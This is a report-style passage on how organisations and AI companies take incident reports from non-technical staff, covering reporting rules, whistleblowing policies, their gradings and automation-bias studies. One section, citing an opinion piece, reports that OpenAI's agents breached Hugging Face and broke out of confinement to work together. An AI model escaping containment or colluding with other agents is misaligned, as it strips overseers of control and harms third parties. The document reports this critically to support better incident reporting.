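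Organisations have some reason not to ask staff to report every correction they make to an AI tool's output. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers tools that write up consultations, says staff should review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. A nurse who corrects a note is therefore doing what the hospital planned for. If every correction were reportable, the nurse might have to file a report after most clinics, and would soon stop filing them.

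A workable rule might be for staff to report a corrected error if it could have hurt someone had it gone unnoticed, or if the same error keeps happening. Under this rule, they would report a missing allergy or a drug name misspelt for the tenth time, but not a misspelt street name.

### A separate form or a field in the existing one

An organisation can create a form just for AI or add a question to the system it already has. The Medicare activity takes the second approach, adding a data field for events attributable to AI. It defines AI to include any electronic tool that supports a clinical decision, so staff don't have to know whether a piece of software is AI. The SWGfL template has schools record AI incidents in their normal systems, and NHS England's scribing guidance sends safety concerns through hospitals' existing incident software. For tools that are medical devices, the NHS guidance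 also refers to the regulator's Yellow Card scheme.

Evidence from general practice in England, again about patient safety as a whole, suggests caution about adding another form. Health Innovation Network's *GP PSIRF Year 2 Formative Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the national recording service meant entering the same data twice and had little relevance to primary care. Practices saw the service as a major barrier to adopting the NHS's new approach to safety incidents. According to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026), 573 of 6,235 practices recorded an incident in the national service between January and March 2026. All 205 NHS trusts did, and their records come mainly from local systems that staff already use. Practices are also far smaller than trusts and differ from them in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap double entry explains.

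Without a dedicated field, though, the totals don't show which incidents involved AI. "IT systems or software" was among the most common specific factors in those national records, but the category would include a crashed printer server as well as a false allergy note. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes a specialist, Economou, who says many healthcare settings have no consistent way to link a safety event to a particular AI system. A field for the tool's name, with "don't know" as an acceptable answer, would help.

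A separate form makes more sense where no incident system exists, as in many offices. It can also use the Indian committee's three prompts and go straight to someone who understands the tool. Where a working system exists, adding one field to the existing form seems better, because staff already know where to find it.

### Who judges how serious it is

Defra gives this job to the line manager and the asset owner. Northfields, a Hertfordshire school, instructs staff in its *Staff AI Tool Declaration Form* to report suspected data incidents and inappropriate AI content directly to the headteacher, who decides what to do. St Anne's Brown Edge, a school in Staffordshire, uses the SWGfL template's sentence unchanged, so its staff must report to "the relevant internal teams". It would help them more by saying who to contact, as Northfields does. But naming a manager is risky if that manager chose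 the tool or is responsible for the mistake.

NHS England lets any member of staff make the first grading of harm in a patient safety record. The grading can be a best guess based on limited information, and the reporter or a reviewer can change it later. This approach is sensible for AI incidents too, because staff can describe the harm they have seen even when they can't explain it.

Staff must grade only the harm that occurred. If a pharmacist catches a false allergy note in time, the correct grade is "no harm", the same as for a trivial slip. NHS England notes that organisations can use these grades to decide which incidents to review first, so they may leave a near miss that could have killed someone until last. For incidents that involved no patient, the national form also includes a question about whether the incident creates an imminent risk of severe harm or death. A form for AI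 incidents could include that question in every case.

Staff also need to know what will happen after they report. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, a self-assessment for organisations, checks whether they tell reporters how they will handle a report, when they have finished with it and what the outcome was. It suggests 72 hours as a rule of thumb for responding. Defra tells staff who will assess the incident but doesn't promise them a reply. The self-assessment distinguishes anonymity, where the organisation collects no personal data from the reporter, from confidentiality, where only the intended recipient can link a report to a person. A mailbox like Doncaster's can offer confidentiality at best, since an ordinary work email shows the sender's name.

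### Turning a legal definition into questions

NHS England's scribing guidance includes the UK definition of a serious incident involving a medical device. It covers events that directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to death, a serious deterioration of health, or a serious public health threat. The duty to report such incidents falls on the manufacturer, which depends on hearing about them from hospitals. A clerk on a ward could not apply the definition as it stands, but could answer these questions:

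| Part of the definition | Question for the clerk |
|---|---|
| An event involving the device | Does what the AI tool wrote or did clash with anything else you know or can see? |
| "Directly or indirectly" | Has anyone used it, or might they use it, to decide something about a patient's care? |
| Led, might have led or might lead to | Has anyone been hurt or become more ill? If not, could they have, or could they still? |
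| Public health threat | Could the same thing be happening to other patients? |

The clerk should report if the answer to the first question is "yes" and the answer to any other question is "yes" or "don't know".

Suppose the clerk is preparing a discharge letter. The AI note has "no known allergies", but the GP's referral letter mentions penicillin. The clerk has enough to file a report, because the documents conflict and a pharmacist might rely on the note. The clerk doesn't need to find out which document is right, and can report the conflict without knowing whether the patient has had penicillin or whether other notes have the same fault.

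The word "serious" was deliberately removed from the questions because a clerk can't assess a deterioration in health. Instead, the clinical safety officer applies the legal test after the report arrives. The drawback is that the questions cover much more than the law does, particularly because "don't know" counts as "yes".

### How wide should the rule be?

Whether a broad reporting rule is worth the extra work depends on how many more incidents it finds and how long the extra reports take to check. In an invented example, an AI tool drafts 1,000 notes, and 10 contain a harmful error. Under a broad rule, staff report anything in a note that looks wrong, while under a narrow rule they report only errors that they believe caused serious harm or would have. Each report takes 15 minutes to triage.

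| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 36 | 4 |
| Reports of a harmful error | 6 | 2 |
| Harmful errors that nobody reports | 4 | 8 |
| Triage time | 9 hours | 1 hour |

The broad rule finds four more harmful errors for eight more hours of work, or two hours for each extra error. The average under the broad rule is only an hour and a half per error, but the two-hour figure is the one to use when choosing between the rules. If staff take ten minutes to write each report, the 32 extra reports add another hour and 20 minutes per extra error.

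A broad reporting rule looks worth the time it takes for a tool that writes medical notes, because few hospitals would refuse to spend a morning finding an error that could put a patient in intensive care. Staff also don't have to predict how bad the harm might have been. And the reports can reveal patterns. One caseworker's report of an odd score may look trivial, but five such reports about claimants with two surnames point to a fault that has probably affected many more.

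The argument for the narrow rule is that it makes triage easier. Under the broad rule, only one report in six describes a harmful error. A team reading reports in random order would need three hours to read 12 of them and find two harmful errors on average. Under the narrow rule, it would find two in one hour. A team with less than three hours for triage would therefore find more harmful errors under the narrow rule. The broad rule's 30 false alarms may also lead the team to start skimming reports.

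The broad rule becomes harder to justify as tools improve. If only 10 notes in 10,000 contained a harmful error and staff still raised false alarms at the same rate, the broad rule would produce about 309 reports and the narrow rule about 22. Each extra incident caught by the broad rule would take about 18 hours of triage. That might still be worthwhile for allergies, but probably not for meeting minutes.

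Reports from English hospitals show what a broad rule brings in at scale, though they cover patient safety in general, not only AI. The national service received reports of 804,069 incidents between January and March 2026. Of the incidents with a harm grade, 94.2 per cent caused no physical harm or only low harm, and about 1 per cent involved severe harm or death. Many of the low-harm reports describe real errors, but nobody could investigate 800,000 incidents in depth, so a rule this broad works only with a quick initial sort of the reports.

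A quick sort would also reduce the work of handling AI reports. If triage took five minutes per report instead of 15, finding each extra incident in the original example would take 40 minutes. The broad rule seems better for most organisations that are just starting and have a modest number of reports. If they later get too many, they can tighten the rule, using past false alarms to tell staff what to leave out. Broadening a narrow rule is harder, because there is no record of the eight harmful errors that nobody reported.

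## How do AI companies take reports from their own staff?

When AI developers publish a way for staff to report concerns, it tends to be a whistleblowing policy rather than an incident form. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers, of which only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. OpenAI's policy lets staff report almost any risk from the company's AI, while Anthropic's covers breaches of a single safety framework.

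### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, the extended workforce and anyone else who provides services to the company. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. One of its examples is a model "producing unsafe, biased, or misleading outputs that could cause harm". Because the definition includes potential harm, it covers AI hazards and near misses as well as AI incidents.

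OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns through normal business channels, such as research, product launches and safety discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. It asks people to escalate a concern when discussion isn't resolving it. This suits an engineer who already takes part in those discussions, but an office manager's normal channel is probably a line manager who knows no more about AI than they do. OpenAI expects managers to pass issues on promptly.

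Anyone can also report directly to the Compliance team at any time, or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. The line accepts anonymous reports, and the company can reply through it without learning who the reporter is.

Compliance then reviews the concern with people who know the subject, to check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. The reviewers may be satisfied that this is the case, or they may take the matter to senior leadership, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or a safety committee of the board. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

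OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days, assigns an investigator who gathers documents and interviews people, and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no deadlines for safety concerns, and promises only to tell the person who raised the concern when the review is over.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. Two researchers can disagree about whether to release a model based on the same test results, and investigating who broke a rule would not help them. But the review makes less sense for an incident. If a contractor reports that a chatbot has told someone to mix bleach with ammonia, there may be no decision to review, and somebody needs to find and fix the fault. Compliance would presumably pass the report to engineers, but the policy has no step for this.

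It is also hard for staff outside the technical teams to tell the two categories apart. A breach of OpenAI's own AI policies counts as misconduct only if it is intentional. An office manager who hears that a team skipped a safety test is unlikely to know whether the team did it on purpose. Since only misconduct comes with deadlines and an investigator, the policy gives people a reason to accuse a colleague rather than simply describe what happened.

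The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who speak out from inside AI companies, sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on an earlier version of its Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly meets eight of them. AIWI also points out that OpenAI doesn't restrict who can use the anonymous line, which goes further than SB 53 requires. The policy still has gaps. For example, a reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no right to appeal, and it is unclear whether staff could enforce the promise of no retaliation where the law doesn't already protect them.

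### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its policy in December 2025 and updated it in February 2026. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, those risks include chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. A chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice would not normally breach the RSP.

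Anthropic's staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service. As AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they are about that officer. The company handles breaches of the law and of its other rules under a separate, unpublished policy.

The February update separated informal outreach from formal reports. Informal outreach does not trigger an investigation, so an employee can ask whether something they saw might break the RSP without accusing anyone. This helps staff without technical training, who may never have read the RSP closely. But an office manager who informally describes a skipped test and gets a reassuring answer may believe they have reported it, when no investigation has begun.

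The policy also provides for quarterly updates to the board and periodic tests of the hotline. These tests can show whether a call reaches the right person, but not how many staff would think of calling.

Besides the anonymous RSP line, the Anthropic hub describes an emergency alerting system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Together, these channels come close to separating incident reports, concerns and whistleblowing, which is sensible. However, Anthropic mentions anonymity only for the RSP line, so someone who is nervous about reporting an ordinary AI error has a promise of confidentiality but no published way to report it anonymously.

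### Three reports under the two policies

Suppose three people without technical training each notice a problem. All three cases are invented.

| What happens | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter sees the company's own model rank people returning from parental leave last | AI safety concern, and possibly misconduct if it breaks discrimination law | Outside the RSP policy. The recruiter could use the general forum or the unpublished policy on breaches of the law |
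| An office manager hears that a team skipped a required safety test | AI safety concern, or misconduct if the team did it on purpose | Within the RSP policy if the RSP requires the test. The manager can ask informally first |
| A contracted data labeller sees a chatbot encourage self-harm | AI safety concern | Outside the RSP policy. The emergency system fits best, if contractors can use it |

The recruiter would probably find it easier to report at OpenAI, where biased output is on the list of examples, than at Anthropic, where they would first have to work out which channel applies. The office manager may be better off at Anthropic, where they can find out whether the test mattered before deciding to make a formal report.

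The labeller would have the most trouble at either company. In a footnote to its policy, OpenAI tells its extended workforce to report to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The footnote is in the section on misconduct, so it shouldn't apply to a chatbot's answers. But a labeller could easily miss that and tell the staffing agency, where perhaps nobody understands the problem or knows whom to pass it to.

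It is less clear which channels a labeller at Anthropic can use. In survey answers the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025, the company said that it protects contractors from retaliation and doesn't limit what or how they can report. A month later, AIWI was still trying to find out how far the RSP policy covered the extended workforce. The hub presents the three internal channels as being for employees, and its summary of the supplier code of conduct mentions labour rights and data protection but not AI incidents. A labeller could write to the address Anthropic gives users for reporting safety problems, though a report about unreleased work would be out of place there.

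Both companies could fix much of this by putting a "report a problem" button in the labelling software and telling staffing agencies where to send any reports they receive.

### Companies that have not published a policy

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published whistleblowing policies by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. Other documents and the companies' statements to the institute describe some of their arrangements.

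Google's code of conduct describes ways to raise a concern and covers the extended workforce. But in the Future of Life Institute's November survey, Google DeepMind said contractors have fewer reporting channels than employees. xAI said its policy covers violations of laws and regulations, but did not select the option for credible safety concerns that don't involve a specific policy violation. A recruiter at xAI who noticed a harmful but lawful error would therefore have to rely on a manager being willing to help.

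Meta has a general whistleblower policy available to its staff, and told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing a protocol for AI risks. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and every report will go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Reports should therefore get attention quickly, but it would be awkward if one were about either of them. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel for users to report problems.

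### How outsiders grade the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups: reporting channels, protection of whistleblowers, investigations, governance of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. A company's overall score is the average of its five group scores. The results for six developers follow, and the earlier ones come from the institute's November 2025 grading.

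| Developer | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.5 |

The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.5 or less both times.

The large gap between the top four companies and the rest probably reflects a real difference, at least in how much they disclose, but the order of the top three isn't informative. In July, the institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous reporting with two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy offers it and an older policy had earned 10 in November. Restoring the 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to 5.6.

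Another error raised OpenAI's score, and it matters more here. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for promising to acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months, but those promises apply only to reports of misconduct. AIWI also welcomed the deadlines without noting this limit. If the institute had graded how OpenAI treats AI safety concerns and given zero for both items, the company would have scored 4.6, or 4.8 with the anonymity score restored.

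Changes between the two editions are also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that nothing had changed since the previous survey, yet its score rose by 0.7. Its mark for protecting the people who handle reports rose from zero to 8, while its mark for two-way anonymity fell from 10 to zero. The graders seem to have judged the same arrangements differently. Part of Meta's rise may reflect newly available information rather than better arrangements. The institute gives zero wherever it has no information, and Meta's answers appear in the 2026 survey but not in the earlier one.

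This rule makes a zero ambiguous. In July, every company except Meta scored zero for training all employees to use the system, but some of them may well train their staff without publicising it. Training is also the item that would matter most to a recruiter or a labeller, yet a company that went from no training to excellent training would gain only 0.4 points overall.

AIWI takes a simpler approach and rates only how much companies disclose. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels:

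- At level 0, a company says that it has a policy but gives no details that outsiders could assess.
- At level 1, it publishes the policy, including who can report, how it investigates and what protection it offers.
- At level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation, and surveys of whether staff know about the system and trust it.

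OpenAI reached level 1 in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that this came a few months after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic followed in December 2025, with a policy that AIWI calls partial. None of the companies that AIWI rates has reached level 2, though Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and has informally shared some information about how staff use the system. The standard isn't unrealistic, since 54 per cent of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

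AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their policies, so it has a stake in how these ratings are received. At least one developer has objected to the campaign. AIWI's co-founder Karl Koch told Transformer that a company he declined to name had sent the organisation a cease-and-desist letter.

### What a grade cannot show

Both gradings depend on what companies write down or tell the graders, so they can't show whether a labeller has heard of the hotline, whether anyone answers it, or whether reports lead to fixes. A company with attentive managers could hear about more incidents than one with a better policy that its staff haven't read.

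Meta's policy score more than doubled, while an arbitration ruling the company had sought barred a former director from promoting her memoir or disparaging Meta, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The Future of Life Institute itself thinks such conduct undermines Meta's score. An employee deciding whether to report something may have heard about the memoir but never read the policy.

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies, and found that a large share did not know about their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. One person wrote in its anonymous survey, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures", and added that it felt uncomfortable to ask. This evidence is thin. AIWI doesn't give the number of people it interviewed or their jobs, and people who are unhappy with their employer may be more willing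 to talk to a whistleblowing charity. But if engineers at these companies don't know the system, receptionists probably don't either.

Only level 2 data could settle this, and even then a low number of reports could mean few problems or a lot of under-reporting. Breaking the number down by the reporter's type of job would help outsiders see whether anyone beyond the research teams ever used the channel. Figures for small groups would need care, since attributing a report to "a contractor in the Dublin office" might identify the person who made it.

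### Cases from inside AI companies

The cases that have become public mostly involve specialists, and outsiders usually learned of them because something had gone wrong.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a co-written opinion piece, reports that OpenAI disclosed its agents' July breach of Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it. It says OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until external investigators found it, and failed to monitor its agents' reasoning even after catching them breaking out of confinement to work together. If so, the company had an early warning and didn't do enough with it, a failure at the last step of the reporting chain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has conceded that the company was slower to disclose such incidents than it would have liked.

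Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that staff emailed concerns that the newest models were not being properly monitored during testing. The employees in a position to know this were presumably technical staff. If the headline is right, OpenAI ignored their warnings.

In two further cases, specialists lost their jobs for disputed reasons. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

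That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for outside evaluators looking into the Hugging Face breach. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. According to Koch, one of the three says an IT error let her open an executive's email by accident and that she reported it within minutes. Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. But a clerk who had read about the firings might well decide not to report having pasted the wrong file into a chatbot.

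Other insiders have raised AI safety concerns anonymously through the press. AIWI counted sixteen such cases between March 2025 and February 2026. Much of this evidence comes from one group of campaigners, because Koch leads AIWI and co-wrote both of the opinion pieces above. It is also skewed, because a report that a company handled quietly and well would rarely make the news.

None of these accounts identifies a recruiter, an office worker or a labeller as the person who first noticed. The closest case is from xAI, which asked more than 200 employees to record videos of their faces and conversations to train its chatbot, Grok. According to the Future of Life Institute, anonymous insiders leaked internal documents to Business Insider in July 2025 because they were worried about misuse of their likenesses and about consent forms that gave the company "perpetual" rights to the data. Seeing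 the problem required no technical training. xAI had not responded publicly by late 2025.

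## Can staff without technical training recognise an AI incident?

At xAI, staff could see the problem because the company was asking for recordings of their faces. Most AI errors are harder to spot. An employee may not see that the output is wrong, may see that something is wrong but not know that AI was involved, or may correct the error without thinking of it as an incident.

A good reporting form can remind a nurse that the note-writing software uses AI, or that a corrected error still counts as an incident. It can't help a nurse who believes a wrong note, so that problem needs a different remedy. Experiments give fairly strong evidence that people often believe wrong output. The evidence on whether staff overlook that a tool uses AI, or dismiss errors that were corrected, is thinner and comes mostly from hospitals.

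### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with staff without technical training. The participants were 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people claim benefits. The researchers gave each of them 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food stamps. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and as many as 21 of the 45 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

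On the questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone were right 38 per cent of the time. Those who saw the wrong suggestion were right 18.5 per cent of the time. The largest fall was on easy questions, from 75 to about 30 per cent. So of every 75 caseworkers who would have got an easy question right on their own, roughly 45 got it wrong after reading the chatbot's answer. (Only four of the questions were easy, so this figure is rough.)

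The caseworkers also couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is practically zero. They reported following its suggestions about 70 per cent of the time, and their level of agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. People who can't distinguish 60 per cent accuracy from 100 per cent are unlikely to notice a fall from 95 to 85 per cent, so organisations may not be able to rely on staff to report a tool that slowly gets worse.

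The experiment probably overstates the problem in some ways. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, whereas a caseworker in an office can open the policy manual. The questions were deliberately difficult, and 37 per cent of participants failed an attention check. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone trusted the chatbot, because a caseworker might have doubted the suggestion but had no better answer.

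### Doctors and other experts

Knowing the subject well helps, but less than one might expect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

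Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points. That is an average over six cases, and the flawed set had errors in only three. If the three sound recommendations didn't lower scores, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

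*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how much experience protects people from wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table compares the radiologists' results with those of the Los Angeles caseworkers. The comparison figure for caseworkers is their accuracy with no suggestion, and for radiologists it is their accuracy with a correct suggestion.

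| Group | Comparison | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, easy questions | 75% | 30% |
| Caseworkers, medium questions | 54% | 22% |
| Caseworkers, hard questions | 22% | 13% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not when the AI was.

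Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent). Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9 per cent.

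The 7 per cent rate is calculated from all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. This explains part of the difference, but the order of events may matter too. The pathology experts committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's, while the caseworkers saw the question and the suggestion together. If that explains some of the gap, an employer could get more errors noticed by having staff write down their own answer first, at least for decisions important enough to justify the time.

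### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or contradictory evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Nearly all the experiments above test how people respond to wrong advice. The recruiter's case is closer to overlooking a problem, because the ranking software leaves out some applicants but never displays anything false.

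The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the bias partly to mental shortcuts and partly to a belief that the system knows better. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, and that junior trainees and clinicians outside their specialty agree with wrong output more often. A clerk using an AI assistant on an unfamiliar tax question is in much the same position as a clinician working outside their specialty.

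Some of what researchers measure as automation bias may be ordinary deference to a confident colleague. Gaube and colleagues gave people advice written entirely by humans and labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made people less accurate whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

People also reject correct advice. In the West Point study, both groups did this more often than they followed incorrect advice. The caseworkers got only 65 per cent of hard questions right even when every suggestion they saw was correct. Telling staff to distrust AI in general could therefore lead them to reject good answers, and might fill the incident mailbox with reports of output that was fine.

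### How design hides or reveals an error

An AI's explanations of its output can fail to help staff recognise its errors. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians which parts of the image the AI had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

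A more direct warning did better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors six cases, with deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. The traffic light also depends on the models' ratings, so if all three make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light next to a wrong answer.

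In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that design is to blame. They used a language model to identify how the AI had behaved in 214 workplace incidents from the AI Incident Database, then compared that behaviour with what workers who knew the tasks had said they wanted. In 83 per cent of the incidents, a mismatch between the two had contributed to the incident.

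That headline figure deserves little weight. The most common mismatch was a "basic" AI where workers wanted a "precise" one, which describes almost any tool that gives a wrong answer. The figure also relies on a language model's judgements about whether each incident would have happened without the mismatch, and on a database made up mostly of cases that made the news.

In human resources, the systems involved in incidents tended to give fast, definitive decisions where staff wanted an explanation they could question. Amazon's software for managing its Flex delivery drivers, for example, decided whom to drop largely on punctuality and made no allowance for traffic or weather. Human resources staff who see only the decision have nothing to check it against. None of the 214 incidents involved harm caused by an AI that was too explainable or too open to challenge.

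### Not knowing that AI was involved

Pennsylvania has the largest database of patient safety reports of its kind in the US, with more than 300,000 new reports in 2024. For *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025), Matthew Taylor, a researcher at the Patient Safety Authority, searched this database for events involving AI. Taylor found very few reports that described AI as a cause or contributing factor, but doesn't give a number.

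According to most of the reports in his sample, AI had caught a problem. Often it had spotted something on a scan that a person had missed. In other cases it correctly predicted that a patient was about to get out of bed, but staff couldn't get there before the patient fell. In the few reports where AI was at fault, it had misread an image, or a new program had produced so many notifications that staff reportedly found an urgent result late. The notification problem is easy to overlook as an AI incident, because every notification might have been accurate.

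Taylor suggests several reasons why the true number could be higher:

- Staff may not know that a device or program uses AI, or that its design contributed to the event.
- They may know but not write it down, so analysts can't find the report.
- A clinician may follow a poor recommendation that nobody recognises as poor until much later.

The authority therefore asks staff to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their description, name the software or device, and give the full context. This should help analysts, but only where the reporter already knows that AI was involved. A nurse who thinks of the bed sensor as "the alarm" will call it that in the report. A field for the tool's name would help. Software may also help find such reports afterwards. Rebecca Jones, who directs the authority's data research, told the Betsy Lehman Center that language models could pick out relevant reports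 that keyword searches miss.

Reports about medical devices have the same gap. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated With FDA Medical Device Reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They judged 25 per cent to be potentially related to AI, while 35 per cent held too little information to tell. On those figures, the share potentially related to AI could be from 25 to 60 per cent.

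Newer counts are larger but no clearer. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, for 36 of 691 devices. According to iTiger's *AI Integration in Hospitals Brings Risks of Surgical Errors and Misidentified Organs*, Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 involving products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, about 8 per cent, mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

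Neither count shows how often the AI was at fault. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the example of a blood glucose monitor with 275 reported events, many of them reported as user error. In one case, the user had tested with an expired strip. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, looked at 20 regulators' databases around the world and found that most of the databases don't mark which devices use AI. It seems unreasonable to expect a ward clerk to recognise which devices use AI if regulators can't readily tell.

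### Correcting an error and moving on

Staff who catch an error may not recognise it as an incident, and Jones suspects this is true of many clinicians. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but two sets of figures give some indication.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a language model to advise clinicians. Reviewers who went through 1,469 patient visits afterwards found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Of these recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes and 48 did not. So clinicians let through more than half, which fits the experiments, but the other 48 look like near misses. A clinic that relied on its staff to report such things would have needed them to see a rejected suggestion as worth a form. (Harmful advice did not necessarily lead to harm. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant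 difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events that its researchers attributed to the tool.)

Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* reports on 266 safety events involving AI devices in the FDA's database. Only 4 per cent were near misses in which a user saw the danger and stepped in, while 16 per cent involved harm to a patient. In hospital reporting generally, events without harm far outnumber those with it. Users of these devices may rarely catch errors in time, but it seems at least as likely that they catch them and don't tell the regulator, particularly since the FDA requires reports from manufacturers but not from health professionals.

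### What staff notice that specialists miss

The same Pennsylvania newsletter that carried Taylor's article describes how a nurse noticed a failure of pagers, rather than AI, during a Sunday night shift. At about 10 p.m. she realised that her pager wasn't receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat, although it had worked at seven. She sent it a test page, which didn't arrive, then tested the other nurses' pagers and found that none worked. She had a colleague watch the heart monitors and checked with the nursing supervisor. The failure affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed until she raised it. She told the engineers, who restarted the system. She could recognise the failure without understanding the paging system because she knew about her patient's irregular heartbeat and expected the pager to alert her to it.

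In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of an AI system's responses, and most often identified them when they oversaw its work. One response described a feature of the heart that the scan report didn't mention. A cardiologist could find that error by comparing the response with the report, whereas the food-stamp caseworkers could check the chatbot only against their memory.

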